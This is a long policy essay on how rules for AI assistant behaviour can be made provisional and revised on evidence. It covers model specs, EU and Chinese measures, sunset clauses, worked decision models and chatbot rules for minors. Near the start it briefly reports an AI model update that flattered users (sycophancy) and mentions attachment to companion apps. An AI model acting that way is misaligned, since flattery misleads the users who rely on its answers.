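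Publishing a rule does not guarantee that models follow it. The February 2025 version already told models not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI's launch checks did not yet include a test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update two months later. The published rule still let outsiders tell that the flattery was a failure by OpenAI's own standards and not a deliberate choice. If each rule came with a test and the latest result, readers could also see which rules the current model follows.

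Anthropic published a constitution for its assistant, Claude, in May 2023. The first version was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and during training the model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind its guidance. The company expects parts of the new document to look mistaken later and says it will keep revising it. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments but made the decision itself.

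Two editions in under three years could mean that the principles were stable or that the company was slow to revise them. Anthropic also publishes its apps' system prompts and changes them much more often, so some changes to Claude's everyday behaviour appear there first.

Neither document limits reliance, since each applies to the company's main models, which serve very large numbers of people from the day of release. No rule in either document lapses if the company fails to support it. A company could test a new behaviour as Chrome tests a new feature. For example, it could let an assistant end answers with teasers in 0.5% of conversations for 24 weeks, then remove them unless a comparison showed that users benefited. It already has the tools, since A/B tests work in much the same way, but it would have to commit publicly to the end date and the measure of success before seeing the results.

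Such a cap would protect most users from a bad default, but it might not prevent attachment among the few in the trial. A person who has confided in an unusually warm assistant for 24 weeks may miss it badly. Telling participants at the start that the behaviour is temporary, as Chrome tells developers, would help a little. Shorter trials would be safer for behaviours that create attachment.

### The EU's code of practice

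The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The duties took effect in August 2025, before detailed technical standards existed, and the Act fills the gap with a provisional code of practice. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the law until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

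Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand organisations and individuals. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

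The Commission's AI Office organises any revision, and the Commission and the member states judge whether a code is adequate. The Act requires the office to encourage updates, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no date for them. The main evidence comes from the companies, which must assess their most capable models, report serious incidents and re-examine their own safety procedures at least once a year. These duties are stronger than those in either company's behaviour document. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break it.

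The code is of limited use here because its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and concentrates on severe dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The chapter also lists harmful manipulation, but an assistant that is slightly too agreeable would probably fall well below that threshold. The EU has created a fairly good system for revising rules about catastrophic risks but left everyday conversational defaults mostly to other laws, such as the Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act.

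### China's interim measures

Chinese regulators often put the word "interim" in the title of a rule. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. A stricter draft, published three months earlier, had made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version required them to take effective steps to improve both.

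The measures have no expiry date and do not require a review. By the end of 2025 the agencies had not amended the text but had added separate rules, including one on labelling AI-generated content. The agencies can easily change or replace the measures because doing so does not require a new law. They do not have to publish evidence for a change, although they usually invite comments on drafts.

The label "provisional" is a poor guide to how long a Chinese rule will last. China introduced provisional regulations on value-added tax at the start of 1994 and replaced them with a permanent law 32 years later, in 2026.

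In December 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration published draft interim measures on human-like AI services, meaning products that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a human to take over when a user talked about suicide. It would also have barred companies from designing services to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. The agency adopted a final version in 2026.

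The draft required a safety assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. This is almost the reverse of Chrome's cap, because a service that reaches the threshold is inspected but can keep growing. The threshold gives small services room to experiment and directs officials to the products that most people rely on. But by the time a companion app has a million users, many of them may already be attached to it, as Replika's were in 2023. Limiting growth until the assessment was complete would address that problem better.

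The two-hour reminder is an example of a rule that should be provisional in practice as well as in name. In the experiments on scrolling, people often ignored reminders, and no experiment described here has tested one in a companion app. Regulators could assign different intervals to different apps and require the companies to report how soon people stopped and whether they came back.

| Norm | Who can change it | Evidence used | Changes |
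|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | Internal tests, incidents, users' feedback, a public survey | Six versions from May 2024 to December 2025 |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Its own judgement, comments from experts and from its models | Replaced in January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office organises revisions, and the Commission and member states assess them | Consultation, companies' assessments and incident reports | Three drafts, then a final version in July 2025 |
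| China's 2023 interim measures | The agencies that issued them | No stated requirement, but public comments on drafts | No amendments by the end of 2025, but separate rules added |

### Standards still being written

The standards meant to replace the EU's provisional arrangements have been delayed. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed their 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties that depended on the standards. Such delays tend to entrench whatever companies do in the meantime. The code of practice could also last a long time, since companies can keep using it until a harmonised standard replaces it.

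International standards mostly deal with how companies manage AI. ISO's main AI standard, published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures, but it does not specify how warm an assistant should be. ISO normally reviews a full standard every five years, and an AI company can replace its models several times in that period. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028.

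Technical standards for AI agents may affect behaviour sooner. The proposed WebMCP would let websites offer their functions directly to AI agents, so that an agent could book a ticket without clicking through the page. Chrome was running an origin trial of it in 2026. One of the Igalia hosts asked about a report that another company had already turned it on for all users of a browser built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome.

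Byers replied that Chromium maintains code only for features it has launched itself. If Chrome dropped WebMCP, the other company would have to maintain the feature alone. Chrome could also launch a revised version under a new name to avoid a conflict. Both policies keep Chrome free to change the design, but websites built on the early version would still have to rewrite their code.

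## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, just as a Chrome origin trial ends on schedule unless its developers get an extension. A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force until legislators change it.

### When legislators do nothing

Legislatures have more work than time, so a law's future often depends on what happens if they do nothing. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in this default. Opponents of a permanent law have to get a repeal through every committee and vote. When a temporary law is about to expire, its supporters have to get a renewal through the same steps, and opponents only need to block it once. A review clause leaves the burden with opponents, although the review may give them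 evidence and an occasion to use it.

The idea behind sunset clauses is at least as old as the U.S. Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate publicly, at least every two years, whether to keep an army.

Both kinds of clause allow mistakes. Suppose a legislature has 100 rules, of which 70 are worth keeping and 30 are not. It finds time to decide on 35 of the rules worth keeping and 15 of the others, and always decides correctly.

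| | Bad rules that stay | Good rules that end |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | 15 | 0 |
| Sunset clause | 0 | 35 |

If 70 of the rules were bad and 30 good, review clauses would leave 35 bad rules in force and sunset clauses would end 15 good ones. More generally, let *p* be the chance that a rule is a mistake, *K* the harm from keeping a bad rule and *L* the harm from losing a good one. A sunset clause does less harm when

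*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

How often legislators find time to decide affects how much the choice of clause matters, but not which clause is better. When nobody has measured a risk, all three numbers are guesses, though people can often estimate the harm from losing a rule better than the chance that the rule is a mistake.

### Colorado and the other states

*Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for Congress (McMurtry, 2002), traces the modern sunset law to the 1930s. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Roosevelt that the government should abolish every agency within ten years of creating it, before the industries it regulated captured it. Roosevelt found the idea very funny and did not act on it.

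The Colorado branch of Common Cause, a citizens' group, took up the idea in the 1970s. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to schedule agencies to close unless legislators voted to keep them. By 1982, 36 states had some version of the law. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) reported that only one, North Carolina, had formally abandoned automatic termination.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the process. Reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few members of the public took part, and legislators closed fewer agencies than they had expected. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, thought the laws had removed only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. In 2002, McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active sunset laws and at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or stopped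 using theirs. Another 13 had never passed one. The remaining six were hard to classify, mostly because they had replaced the original law with another system of reviews.

In a 1992 survey, the states most satisfied with their sunset programmes had shifted reviews from small licensing boards to major agencies, hired enough staff to do them properly, and stopped treating closures as the main aim. Texas, which McMurtry describes as one of the more successful examples, abolished 44 agencies and merged 11 between 1978 and 2001. Its sunset commission estimated potential savings of $42.50 for every dollar spent on reviews. In 1993 the Texas legislature nearly abolished the commission.

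Colorado still uses the sunset process. Legislators there can create an agency for at most 10 years and renew one for at most 15, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*. McMurtry thinks the threat of closure gives the reviews influence even where legislators seldom close an agency. The states' experience suggests that most of the benefit comes from the evaluation, which needs money and staff that an expiry date does not provide.

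### Surveillance powers after 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set about half of its new powers to expire at the end of 2005. Gersen argues that expiry dates suit laws like this because people tend to overestimate new and frightening risks, and politicians often cannot resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act and delays the permanent decision until the fear has faded.

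After an intense debate over renewal and a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent in March 2006. It set a new expiry date for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a person between phones and access to business records.

The government was using the business records section of the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Because the programme was secret, Congress extended the section in 2010 and 2011 without public debate about it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. The following January an independent oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a form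 that ended the bulk collection.

The same section had come up for renewal several times, and Congress restricted it only when the public had evidence of how the government was using it. The expiry date then helped the critics, because supporters needed a new vote to keep any of the power.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but it lapsed in September 2004. Gersen cites a news report that attributed the lapse to election-year politics and lobbying by the National Rifle Association.

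The evidence at the time was inconclusive. A government-funded evaluation in 2004 by the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. This was mainly because the law exempted weapons and magazines made before the ban, and there were enough of these magazines that people could easily buy them throughout the ten years. The ban on new magazines could have its full effect only once the old ones became scarce.

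The ban therefore ended before anyone knew whether it worked. Ten years would have been long enough to evaluate many rules, but Congress chose the ban's length and its exemption separately, and the exemption made ten years too short to evaluate this one.

### The EU's permission to scan messages

A temporary rule can be extended when legislators fail to agree on a permanent one, as happened with the EU's rule on scanning private messages. Since December 2020, EU privacy law has covered online messaging services, so it was doubtful whether companies could legally scan messages for child sexual abuse material. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception that let them do so voluntarily until August 2024. The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, but the Parliament and the member states' governments could not agree on one. In April 2024 they extended the exception to 3 April 2026,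 according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves extension of temporary measures* (2024).

Negotiations on the permanent law began only in December 2025. The Commission proposed extending the exception by another two years, but talks on the extension failed on 16 March 2026 (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*), and the exception expired.

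Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Tar (2026), *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*, reports that lawyers described their position as a legal grey area. During the earlier gap, between December 2020 and the first temporary rule, Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, and reports of abuse material from the EU to the main American clearing house fell by more than half within 18 weeks. A lapse can therefore remove a protection quickly, but in 2026 the largest companies chose to keep scanning despite the legal risk.

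On 9 July the Parliament voted on the governments' proposal to restore the exception. Members reached the absolute majority of 360 votes needed to change the text and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Foo reported for Reuters that the governments accepted this change on 23 July but stressed that they had not agreed to the same exemption in a permanent law. The exception now runs until 3 April 2028. France recorded its "serious concern" about the Parliament's amendment in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026).

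If the 2021 rule had been permanent, the governments could have refused to change it. The expiry date gave privacy advocates a chance to narrow it, but also led to more than three months without a clear legal basis. The extensions made the permanent decision easier to put off, since each one removed the immediate need for it.

### Whether expiry leads to reassessment

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that returns if it lapses. When the EU's exception ended, the remaining law put scanning in doubt, which governments would not accept. When the American weapons ban ended, the older law let people buy the weapons, which enough legislators could accept. Evidence about how the temporary rule had worked does not seem to have decided the result in either case.

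Gersen is more optimistic. He expects legislators to know more by the expiry date than when they first voted, and lobbyists to be more honest when they know they will have to return. But his examples are mixed. Congress refused to extend a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services, which expired in 1992, but kept a tax credit for hiring from certain groups despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. He concludes that Congress neither renews everything automatically nor reliably uses new information, and admits that this rests on anecdotes because nobody had done a comprehensive study.

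His own main case also weakens the argument about honest lobbying. After September 2001, insurers told Congress that they could not price the risk of terrorism because, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes, it had no useful history, and they asked the government to share the losses. But some of them had asked for similar federal support against natural disasters in the three previous Congresses, and the hearings did not dwell on this. Congress created a temporary programme in 2002, renewed it in 2005 with higher thresholds and a new expiry date, and has renewed it several times since.

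Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Their usefulness depends a lot on how the legislature organises the renewal. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 let the House of Commons vote every six months on whether to continue the Act's temporary provisions. The first debate, in September 2020, lasted 90 minutes. Members could only accept or reject the provisions as a whole, so they could not vote to keep sick pay but drop the detention powers. They accepted the provisions by 330 votes to 24.

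*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) considers expiry dates together with parliaments' wider work of examining how laws have turned out. An expiry date makes legislators vote, and scrutiny can give them a basis for that vote.

Scheduled reviews can also fail, because a late review has no automatic consequence. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to re-examine its limits on media ownership every two years, and later changed this to every four. The commission did not finish its 2010 review until August 2016, after combining it with the 2014 review. The existing limits remained in force in the meantime.

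### Paying for renewals

Each expiry date gives interest groups a reason to lobby again. Congress introduced a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies that relied on the credit had to keep asking Congress to renew it, and legislators could offer them an extension each time.

Gersen doubts that this necessarily makes lobbying more expensive overall, because a temporary law is worth less to the people who want it. If a law brings a group a benefit *v* each year, and the group values each year's benefit at *d* times the previous year's, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − *d*), or 20*v* when *d* is 0.95. A two-year law is worth only 1.95*v*, so the group should be willing to spend about a tenth as much to get it. But groups that could not afford to lobby for a permanent law may be able to lobby for a temporary one, so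 total spending could still rise.

The formula also shows why temporary rules may attract less resistance. A company that would fight hard against a permanent ban on a default might tolerate a two-year ban because it has less to lose. Legislators could then pass a rule that would otherwise fail, but they should not read the weak opposition as agreement.

### Waiting for the rule to end

Companies may also respond to a temporary rule by waiting for it to expire. Suppose an AI company would have to spend $10 million redesigning its assistant to comply with a rule, and would pay fines of $2 million a year if it didn't. If the rule were permanent, the redesign would pay for itself after five years. But if the company expected the rule to lapse after three years, ignoring it would cost only $6 million. The company would comply if the fines were above about $3.3 million a year, or if it thought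 renewal likely enough.

Gersen points out that such behaviour distorts the evidence. If companies delay, a rule looks less effective than it would be if permanent, so legislators may end it. Temporary benefits look more effective than they are, because people rush to use them before they expire.

A company can turn off autoplay or change a system prompt in a day, so it gains little by waiting for a temporary rule to expire. Short trials are more likely to produce misleading results when a rule requires the company to retrain a model or give up a source of revenue. This is a reason to use short trials mainly for rules about settings.

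### Experimental laws

*Constitutional sunsets and experimental legislation* (Ranchordás, 2014) studies two instruments that legislators often confuse. A sunset clause gives a rule an end date, usually for everyone it covers, but the end date alone does not provide a comparison. Experimental legislation applies a different rule to some people or places for a limited time, so that officials can compare them with the rest. Congress imposed the weapons ban on the whole country at once, which made its effect harder to separate from other changes in crime.

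The usual objection to sunset clauses and scheduled reviews is that people and companies cannot plan if the law keeps changing. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordás replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this can give people more certainty in the long run. That seems right for laws on products that companies change more often than legislators could change the law. The objection remains strong where people make large commitments based on a rule, such as when a hospital buys equipment.

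Ranchordás (2015) also recommends adjusting the timing of a rule when regulators cannot predict what a new product will do. They can make the rule temporary and test it, or use a sunrise clause, which delays its start so that companies can prepare.

Temporary rules may also serve as a kind of nudge that can free people from path dependence, as *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes. For example, a law could make every streaming service turn autoplay off by default for a year and then lapse. Viewers would learn which setting they preferred, and no service would lose customers to a rival that kept autoplay on.

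If services earned more from autoplay, they would bring it back when the law ended, much as companies would tend to break an agreement to give up infinite scroll. The proposal therefore suits designs that persist because no company wants to change first. A temporary law would at least show which designs those are.

### Dates in AI laws

AI laws contain several kinds of date, and legislators' silence has a different result under each.

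| Provision | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|
| Scheduled evaluations in the EU AI Act | The Act continues unchanged |
| The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act | The power renews for five years |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | The law ends in July 2027 |
| Proposed ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws | The bar would end after ten years |

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on the Act as a whole. The report can lead to a proposal to amend the Act, but no part of the Act lapses if the report is late or legislators ignore it.

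The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act through delegated acts looks more like a sunset clause, because it lasts for five years at a time. But it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object at least three months before each term ends.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 until the delayed technical standards were ready, with fixed dates as a limit. The Parliament and governments preferred fixed dates alone. The Parliament and then the Council approved the change in June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The new dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*,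 notes that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI still took effect in August 2026. That duty affects assistants more directly than the rules for high-risk systems.

If the 2029 date holds, the delay will leave the Commission with about 20 months of experience with the main high-risk duties for its first full evaluation, instead of three years. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to release theirs before December 2027.

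Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that legislators postponed them instead of reconsidering them. People who support the requirements can also object, since the delay leaves the public without these protections and provides no evidence about whether they work. The delay was still reasonable in one respect, because companies would have struggled to follow duties whose technical details did not yet exist.

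### Utah, Colorado and California

Utah has come closest to using a sunset clause to learn about AI. Its 2024 law required companies to disclose that a customer was talking to an AI if the customer asked, and licensed professionals such as doctors to disclose it without being asked. The law also created a state office to study AI and oversee trials by companies. The law was due to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect.

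That March, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed it. Companies now have to answer only clear requests for disclosure, and professionals have to disclose AI use unprompted only in high-risk situations, such as when they use AI to give medical advice. The new office had studied mental health chatbots, and in the same session legislators passed a separate law restricting how companies use what people tell these chatbots. One year was too short to measure effects on users, but the expiry date made legislators reconsider the rule, and the office gave them research to draw on.

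Colorado, which invented the sunset law, postponed its main AI law and then replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027.

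The legislators may have been right that the first version was too burdensome. But they judged it from predictions by companies and campaigners, because no company had ever been required to follow it. If it had taken effect with a three-year sunset clause, they would have had some evidence of its costs and benefits, though companies would have paid to comply in the meantime.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 without an expiry date. Companies must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will provide evidence about one of the most serious risks, but they will not show whether the break reminders work, and the law sets no date for legislators to review the results.

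### Time-limited bars on state AI laws

Some American politicians want to use an expiry date for the opposite purpose, to hold back rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and that Congress needed time to write a national law. Senators discussed a five-year compromise, but it fell through, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

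A temporary ban can last much longer than its first term. In 1998 Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years to protect a young industry. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. By then the industry was no longer young, but its customers were used to paying no tax, and legislators who let the ban lapse would have been blamed for higher bills.

Ten years would also have been a long time for AI assistants, which had been in general use for only about two years when the House voted. Infinite scroll and autoplay became standard in about a decade, so a ten-year bar could have ended after users, companies and other software had adapted to the industry's defaults.

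The bar would also have removed evidence, because when states have different rules, researchers can compare what happens to users in each, much as Ranchordás recommends for experimental laws. A company may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, however, which leaves no difference to study. Supporters of a national law are right that this practice gives one large state influence over the rest. Congress could address that by setting a common minimum and letting a few states test stricter rules for a limited time.

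## Choosing a revisable rule for an AI default

Testing a stricter rule in a few states takes time, and until the results arrive, everyone else lives with the defaults companies have chosen. Legislators therefore have to decide which default should apply in the meantime. That choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be and how soon anyone would notice it.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice about land. They asked when a society should develop a wilderness without yet knowing how much people will value that wilderness later. A society that waits can still develop the land later, but it cannot undo development.

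Suppose that developing a valley would bring a gain of 10, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so a society that had to choose now would do better to develop. If it can wait until it knows the value, it can develop the valley if preservation is worth 0 and preserve it if preservation is worth 18, for an average of 14. Keeping the choice open therefore adds 4, which economists call quasi-option value, and waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than that. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

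The same reasoning favours a default that users can easily leave over one they become attached to. This reasoning applies only if somebody is gathering evidence that could change the decision. Hardly anyone was gathering such evidence while infinite scroll spread, so waiting a little longer would have taught people very little.

### Harms that appear only in use

The main objection to waiting is that people may have to use a technology to discover its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting technologies such as generative AI gradually while society learns about the risks. In their model, this learning continues over time even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". He thinks it works for medicines and buildings,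 but less well for harms that depend on how people respond, such as pupils losing motivation because AI can do their homework.

In the model that Gans proposes instead, a regulator chooses what share of people adopt AI in each of two periods. Each adopter gains *b*, but if the AI is harmful, each also suffers damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator puts the chance of harm at *µ*. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people who use it, so universal use settles the question. If everyone adopts at once and can stop later, the expected result is

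*b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*

Here *δ* is the weight the regulator gives to the second period, when people go on using the AI only if it has proved harmless. Adopting beats not adopting when *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own formula.)

The table shows the share of people who should adopt AI in the first period, according to the model with *b* = 2, *d* = 12 and equal weight on both periods.

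| Chance of harm | Nobody can learn | People learn by using AI and can stop | People learn by using AI and cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | everyone | everyone | 57% |
| 18% | nobody | everyone | 46% |
| 30% | nobody | nobody | nobody |

At 18%, AI does slightly more harm than good on average in the first period. A regulator should still allow it if people can stop using it, because what they learn and can use afterwards outweighs the small loss. If people cannot stop, a launch to about half the population is best at both 15% and 18%, because it provides some evidence while limiting how many people could be stuck using AI if it proves harmful.

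Gans is persuasive that evidence of harm comes from use, but his model assumes that wide use reveals harm by itself. People used Netflix's autoplay for almost eleven years before anyone measured its effect, and we would have learned more from a holdout group than from all those viewers. Learning through use is therefore a better argument for large trials than for immediate full launches. Gans's later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

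### A worked example

Suppose a company has to choose between a warm, engaging assistant and a plain one. The numbers are invented and measure the benefit to an average user over ten years:

- The warm default is worth +2 a year if it is harmless and −10 a year if it is harmful.
- The plain default is worth 0.
- Switching users from either default to the other costs 5, once.
- The chance that the warm default is harmful is 30%.

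If the company launches the warm default and never corrects it, users gain 20 if it is harmless and lose 100 if it is harmful. The average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, or −16. If the company corrects a harmful default after five years, users lose 50 and then another 5 from the switch, so the average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 55, or −2.5.

Starting with the plain default avoids the loss but delays the benefit. If the company switches to the warm version after five years, once evidence has shown it to be harmless, the average is 0.7 × (10 − 5), or +3.5. If a trial provides that evidence in two years, the average is 0.7 × (16 − 5), or +7.7. The table repeats the calculation for a 5% chance of harm and adds a warm default that the company corrects after two years.

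| Policy | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Average at 30% | Average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, never corrected | +20 | −100 | −16 | +14 |
| Warm, corrected after 5 years | +20 | −55 | −2.5 | +16.25 |
| Warm, corrected after 2 years | +20 | −25 | +6.5 | +17.75 |
| Plain, then warm after 5 years if harmless | +5 | 0 | +3.5 | +4.75 |
| Plain, then warm after 2 years if harmless | +11 | 0 | +7.7 | +10.45 |

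At 30%, the best policy is to start with a plain default and run a two-year trial. At 5%, that policy gives +10.45, less than the +16.25 from a warm default that the company corrects only after five years.

The reversal comes entirely from the chance of harm. Compared with a warm default corrected after five years, starting plain with a two-year trial leaves users 9 worse off if the warm version is harmless: 4 from lost benefit and 5 from the switch. It leaves them 55 better off if the warm version is harmful. At a 30% chance of harm, the expected gain is 16.5 and the expected loss is 6.3. At 5%, the gain is only 2.75 and the loss is 8.55. The two are equal at about 14%, so people who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 40% should still agree to start plain.

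That comparison favours the plain default because it assumes that evidence arrives sooner under it. A company could launch the warm version, keep a holdout group and learn the answer in two years. At 30%, this would raise the value of the warm default from −2.5 to +6.5. Starting plain would add only another 1.2, so in this example finding out early matters more than the starting default.

However, the starting default affects whether anyone finds out. A company that profits from warmth has little reason to test it once everyone has it, but a strong reason to test it quickly if it must do so before launch. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. The company in this example may bear none of the −10.

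Trials can also be wrong. If the two-year trial missed a real harm one time in five and nobody checked again, the value of starting plain at 30% would fall from 7.7 to 2.6. This is a reason to keep a holdout group after launch too.

The results must also remain useful when the company replaces its model. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how businesses should time their adoption of AI, a pilot inside a company is worthwhile when the capability it builds survives the next change of model. A trial of how warm an assistant should be would pass that test if the company could set the same level of warmth in later models, but a trial of one model's overall personality might not.

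Finally, the switching cost of 5 assumes there is something to switch to. Gans worries that AI developers will concentrate on a few technical approaches and leave regulators without a safer alternative, so he suggests public funding for neglected approaches. The equivalent precaution for a default is cheaper, because the company only has to keep the plain version working.

### Rules for three behaviours

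The table applies this reasoning to three behaviours. The choices are judgements, and the thresholds and dates below are suggestions.

| Behaviour | Rule | Evidence that should trigger revision | Who must produce it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like companionship for minors | Permanent rule | The rule keeps children from getting help, or milder warmth proves safe for older teenagers | Regulators, using data that companies must supply | The rule stays |
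| Memory on by default for adults | Provisional standard | Users with memory fare worse than those without, or many do not know it is on | Companies, with outside checks | Memory goes off by default |
| Agreement with adult users | Sunset on an official test | Better scores do not go with better results for users | Independent researchers whom the regulator pays | The test expires |

### Companionship for minors

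When a chatbot simulates romance or claims to be human, it offers children little they could not get elsewhere. The possible harm is serious, and researchers could not ethically assign 13-year-olds to a romantic chatbot to measure it. A rule set to expire unless such evidence appeared would therefore almost certainly expire. A permanent ban on these behaviours would still let children use AI for schoolwork.

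Several governments have already made rules of this kind. China has barred companies from offering virtual companions or romantic partners to minors since 15 July 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The final measures kept the safety assessments from the draft, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A text from the Oregon Legislature covers an AI's claims to be human, simulated romance and simulated emotional dependence on a young user.

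New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to users under 18, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. These features include encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot feels human emotions, but also expressing personal opinions and asking unprompted about a user's emotions. A tutoring chatbot might break the law by asking a pupil who seems frustrated how they feel.

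*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". While the bill was before the legislature, the Business Council objected in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that it would cover educational and general-purpose tools. The final text exempts research and customer service tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general assistant that also helps with homework is not exempt.

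These broader clauses would work better as a provisional standard. The attorney general can add to the law's list of features that simulate companionship, but the text gives the office no power to remove any that the legislature listed. The law also has no expiry or review date. If evidence showed that a clause did more harm than good, the legislature would therefore have to change the law, while the attorney general alone could act on evidence for a new restriction.

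Regulators could compare teenagers in New York with teenagers in states without such a law. If distressed teenagers in New York became less likely to reach a crisis line or tell an adult, the state should loosen the rules on emotional conversation. A supervised trial with 16- and 17-year-olds could test whether ordinary friendliness, without romance or claims of feeling, harms them.

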